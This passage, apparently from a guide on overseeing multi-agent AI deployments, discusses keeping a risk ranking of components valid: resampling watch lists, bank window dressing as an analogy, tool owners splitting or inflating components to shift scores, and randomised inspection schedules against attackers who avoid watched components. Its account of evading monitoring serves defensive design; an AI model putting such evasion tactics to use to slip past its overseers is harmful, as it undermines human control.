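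A company needs no legal powers to apply the same criteria to its own suppliers. It can record which agents rely on each shared model, host or login service, what they use it for and how long replacing it would take. It can then ask the most critical suppliers to give advance notice of changes and report incidents promptly, and it can practise switching to substitutes before it needs them.

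## Keeping the ranking valid when people respond to it

Switching to a substitute supplier changes the dependency map, so a ranking made before the switch may no longer describe the system. A ranking can also become less accurate while the system stays the same, because component owners may have reasons to change their components' scores and attackers have reasons to avoid whatever the team watches.

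### Telling real change from noise

Changes such as a new tool, permission or model version should trigger a new ranking at once. In the claims example, changing one agent's model reordered the components.

Other changes happen without announcement, such as when a supplier rewrites a tool's description or a coordinator starts sending most of its work to a different agent. To catch these, a team can save a dated copy of the map with each ranking and compare it with the live system. In MCP-Eco, Tounoussi and colleagues kept separate records of the tools a directory listed and the tools a live server offered when they connected to it. A team could do the same for its own tools.

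The simplest measure of stability is the overlap between two watch lists. If a team watches 8 of 80 components, two lists drawn at random would share fewer than one on average. Even when nothing has changed, though, two real lists will differ somewhat, because each quarter's log contains a different set of tasks. Resampling the log shows how much difference to expect:

1. Draw tasks at random from the quarter's log, returning each one before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the log. Draw whole tasks, because the messages within a task depend on one another.
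2. Score the components using only the sample.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often each component makes the top eight.
4. Compare pairs of the resulting lists to find their usual overlap.

If pairs of resampled lists share seven components on average, but this quarter's list shares only four with last quarter's, the deployment has probably changed and the team should retest the components that moved. Resampling can't correct the rank of a component that the log never recorded, because that component ranks last in every list and so looks stable.

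Exact ranks often depend on differences that chance could produce. If one agent had 12 incidents in a quarter and another had 9, the second would equal or overtake the first in about three in ten resamples. If they ranked eighth and ninth, it would be hard to justify watching only the eighth. It is safer to put them in the same tier, with the same oversight, and to set tier boundaries at wide gaps in the scores. To stop components near a boundary from moving back and forth, a team can move a component up as soon as its score crosses the boundary, but down only after two low scores in a row.

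Bank regulators also use tiers, which they call buckets. The list of global systemically important banks kept the same 29 members from 2024 to 2025, and three changed buckets, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*. But a stable list can still be wrong if banks adjust the figures used to compile it.

### How banks lower their scores

Regulators have scored banks on their year-end figures, and a bank whose score reaches the next bucket must hold more capital. A bank can therefore gain by shrinking its business for a few days around the reporting date, a practice known as window dressing.

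The European Central Bank article *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework* (Torstensson and Welz, 2023) describes the pattern in repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities. Euro-area banks start cutting repos six or seven days before the end of the year. Volumes fall by 25% and take more than ten days to recover. At the end of other quarters, they fall by 12.5%.

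Torstensson and Welz also estimated what 18 large banks would have scored on data from the first three quarters of each year. The official scores were lower than these estimates by 4 basis points on average, and by 7 for the eight banks on the systemic list. The largest gap was 38 basis points, more than a third of the width of a bucket. Because scores are shares of a total, cuts by some banks raise the scores of the rest, which gives every bank a reason to make cuts too.

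A fall at year-end doesn't prove that banks are gaming the score, since customers may do less business over the holidays. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, a Basel Committee working paper, used the bucket thresholds to separate the two explanations. A bank just above or below a threshold has the most to gain from a small cut, whereas holidays affect banks wherever they score. They compared banks near a threshold with banks further away, before and after the framework took effect in 2016, using data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022.

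The two groups had behaved much alike before 2016. Afterwards, banks near a threshold made larger year-end cuts in their privately negotiated derivatives. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the total year-end fall to the framework. That half is €30 trillion, or about 5% of the world total, although these derivatives make up only 6.67% of the score. The evidence for repos was weaker. Naylor and colleagues also cite an estimate that year-end cuts lowered the capital requirements of up to 13 EU banks between 2014 and 2020, and that three of these banks avoided the list.

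Banks dispute this. ISDA, the derivatives trade association, and two other industry groups argued in their *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024) that the evidence was not robust. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, reports in *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* that US data from 2018 to 2023 show no clear case of systematic window dressing. However, those data begin after the framework took effect, so they can't show how banks behaved without it. The cause of a year-end drop also matters less than the dispute suggests, because the year-end figure understates the bank's usual importance either way.

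Regulators have responded by measuring more often. In a March consultation, the Basel Committee (2024) proposed using averages over the year. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window dressing on 16 October and opened a consultation on the whole scoring method.

The number of dates in the average makes a large difference. If repos fall by 25% at year-end and by 12.5% at the other three quarter-ends, an average of those four dates still understates normal volumes by about 16%. Averaging all twelve month-ends would reduce the error to about 5% if repos did not fall at the other eight.

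The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal from March, observes that banks' scores tend to cluster just below the top of a bucket, especially at year-end. The proposal would require daily averages for figures that banks can change easily, such as derivatives, and monthly averages for several others. It would also narrow the buckets in the US version of the score. At present, trimming that score from 230 to 229 lowers a bank's matching capital requirement from 1.5% to 1.0% of its risk-weighted assets. Under the proposal, the same trim would lower the requirement from 1.3% to 1.2%, a fifth as much. On 1 December, the Federal Reserve expected to finalise the rule shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

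A team that ranks AI components can look for the same two patterns: scores bunched just below a boundary, and dips around the scoring date that soon reverse. Averaging over the whole period removes most of the benefit of a brief dip. Increasing oversight in small steps as scores rise reduces the benefit of staying just below a boundary.

### How the owner of a tool could change its score

The evidence so far comes from banks, but the owners of AI tools have comparable options. Suppose the staff who run the document store (D) dislike the extra reviews that come with first place. They could split D into three stores, one each for the research agent, the assessor (A) and the letter writer (L). With an adoption probability of 0.5 on every arrow, the new stores have expected spreads of 1.06, 0.75 and 0.50, compared with 2.16 for D. The highest-scoring one ties for third place with the search tool.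 But if an editor pastes the same false exclusion into all three stores, the expected spread of that exclusion is still 2.16.

The usual rule for drawing the map allows this split because the three stores have different readers. The team therefore needs a second score for each group of components that share an owner, editor or underlying code. US regulators likewise score a bank holding company as a whole. One warning sign is that a high-scoring component disappears just as several smaller ones with the same owner appear.

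A supplier might instead want its tool to look more important, perhaps to attract customers, and could run scripts that call it repeatedly. When scores are shares, this also lowers the scores of other tools. A tool that receives 300 of 1,000 calls has a 30% share, but if another supplier adds 500 fake calls to its own tool, that share falls to 20%. The first tool might then drop off the watch list although nothing about it has changed.

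Counting the tasks that used a tool's output is more reliable than counting calls, especially if the records come from a gateway that the supplier doesn't control. A sudden rise in calls without a matching rise in completed tasks is worth investigating. Popularity is also not a reliable sign that a tool is sound. Huang and colleagues found that insecure authorisation remained common even among Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers that many developers had starred.

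### Attackers and random inspection

An attacker who learns that a team watches only its highest-scoring components will attack the others. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector chooses what to check and an opponent chooses what to attack, each without knowing the other's choice.

Information enters the claims system in two places, the document store and the search tool. A fault does an average of 31 units of damage if it starts in the document store and 8.25 if it starts in the search tool. The insurer has one inspector, who can watch one of these entry points each day and stops any attack there. The attacker picks the target with the larger expected gain.

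| Share of days on the store | Attacker's gain at the store | Attacker's gain at the search tool | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| 79% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 15.5 | 4.1 | 15.5 |
| 0% | 31 | 0 | 31 |

The best schedule makes both targets equally attractive. If p is the share of days on the store, then:

31 × (1 − p) = 8.25 × p

This gives p = 31/39.25, or 79%, and an expected gain of about 6.5. That is a fifth less than the 8.25 the insurer would leave exposed by always watching the store. Choosing at random with equal chances would be much worse, and watching the store on fewer than about 73% of days is worse than watching it every day.

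With m inspectors and n targets that would do damage d(i), the attacker's gain under the best schedule is:

v = (n − m) / Σ [1/d(i)]

The inspectors watch target i on a share 1 − v/d(i) of days, where d(i) is the damage a successful attack on it would do and v is the damage the attacker can expect from attacking any inspected target. If d(i) is less than v, the inspectors leave that target out and recalculate. A third entry point where an attack would do 5 units of damage would need no inspections here, because the attacker can expect 6.5 elsewhere.

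The calculation assumes that the inspector never misses an attack. With a catch rate of 90%, the best split becomes 85% and 15%, and the attacker's expected gain rises to 7.2. If the catch rate falls below about 73%, the inspector should always watch the store, because the store remains the attacker's better target even under constant watch.

It also assumes that the attacker has only one attempt, can reach both targets equally easily and wants to cause the kind of damage the insurer measured. An attacker who can keep trying without penalty has a 69% chance of finding the store unwatched at least once in five days. Each attack the inspector catches should therefore have consequences, such as closing the route it used. The attacker may know the split but must not be able to predict the day's choice, so the insurer should use a random number generator instead of a rota.

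The opposite schedule suits accidents because they don't become more likely where inspections are rare. At the fault rates assumed earlier, the search tool causes more expected harm than the store, so an inspector concerned only with accidents would watch the search tool every day. The insurer could cover both risks by running an automated filter on all search results and randomising the human inspections.

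If attackers are adapting, the damage that starts outside the watch list should rise as the damage that starts inside it falls. If the damage inside falls but the damage outside doesn't rise, the checks might simply be working. To detect a shift to components outside the list, the team has to use some of its inspections on randomly chosen components in the lower tiers.

### Whether to publish the ranking

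The Basel Committee publishes each large bank's indicators, along with the score that puts a bank on the list and the thresholds between buckets. This lets outsiders check the results and banks plan their capital. But banks can also work out how far they are from the next threshold, and so how much to trim their figures.

Publishing a ranking of AI components has similar benefits. Teams that depend on the same tool can share the cost of auditing it, and its maintainers learn that others rely on it. But attackers also learn where an attack would do the most damage, and can guess which components receive less attention.

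How much this helps attackers depends on the inspection schedule. Suppose the insurer always watches the store. If an attacker doesn't know this and chooses between the two targets by coin toss, the expected damage is about 4.1 units. If the attacker finds out which target the insurer watches, the expected damage doubles to 8.25. Under the 79–21 split, the expected damage is 6.5 whether or not the attacker knows the split, because both targets offer the same gain. In this example, a secret watch list is better than the split only if the attacker has less than about a 58% chance of learning it.

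Keeping a ranking secret achieves less for public tools, because an attacker can count the projects that list a tool in their configuration files. Publishing a ranking of these tools would probably help defenders more than attackers. For an internal deployment, a reasonable compromise is to share the scoring method and tiers with the people who run the components, restrict the map, exact scores and damage estimates to those who need them, and tell nobody outside the inspection team which components it will inspect next.

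### Checking the ranking against later incidents

A backtest compares a ranking with what happened after the team made it. The team has to save the ranking beforehand, because it could otherwise adjust the weights until past incidents fit. The procedure is:

1. Save the ranking, the map and the watch list with a date, and save the lists that simpler rules would have produced. Useful rules include watching the coordinator, counting connections, counting messages and choosing the components with the costliest incidents last quarter.
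2. Over the next quarter, trace each incident to the component where it started and record the damage.
3. Calculate what share of the damage started in the components on each list. A random list of 8 out of 80 would average 10%.
4. Check whether the components with higher scores also had larger incidents.

Oversight distorts the results in two ways. First, a good check makes a dangerous component look harmless by stopping its faults early, so the team should score each caught fault by the damage it would have done. The team can estimate that damage by rerunning the fault in a test copy with the check switched off. Second, close inspection makes the watched components look worse, because it uncovers small faults that would go unnoticed elsewhere. Auditing a random sample of work from every tier in equal depth gives a fairer comparison.

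One quarter's data will rarely show whether the ranked list is better than a simple rule. Suppose a team has 100 incidents, of which 60 started in components on its ranked list and 50 in components on the simple rule's list. If 45 started in components on both lists, then 15 started in components only on the ranked list and 5 in components only on the other. If the lists were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. With 20 incidents in the same proportions, the split would be three to one, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 63% of the time. A single very damaging incident can also determine which list accounts for the larger share of damage, so the team should report the number of incidents alongside that share and pool several quarters before replacing the simple rule.
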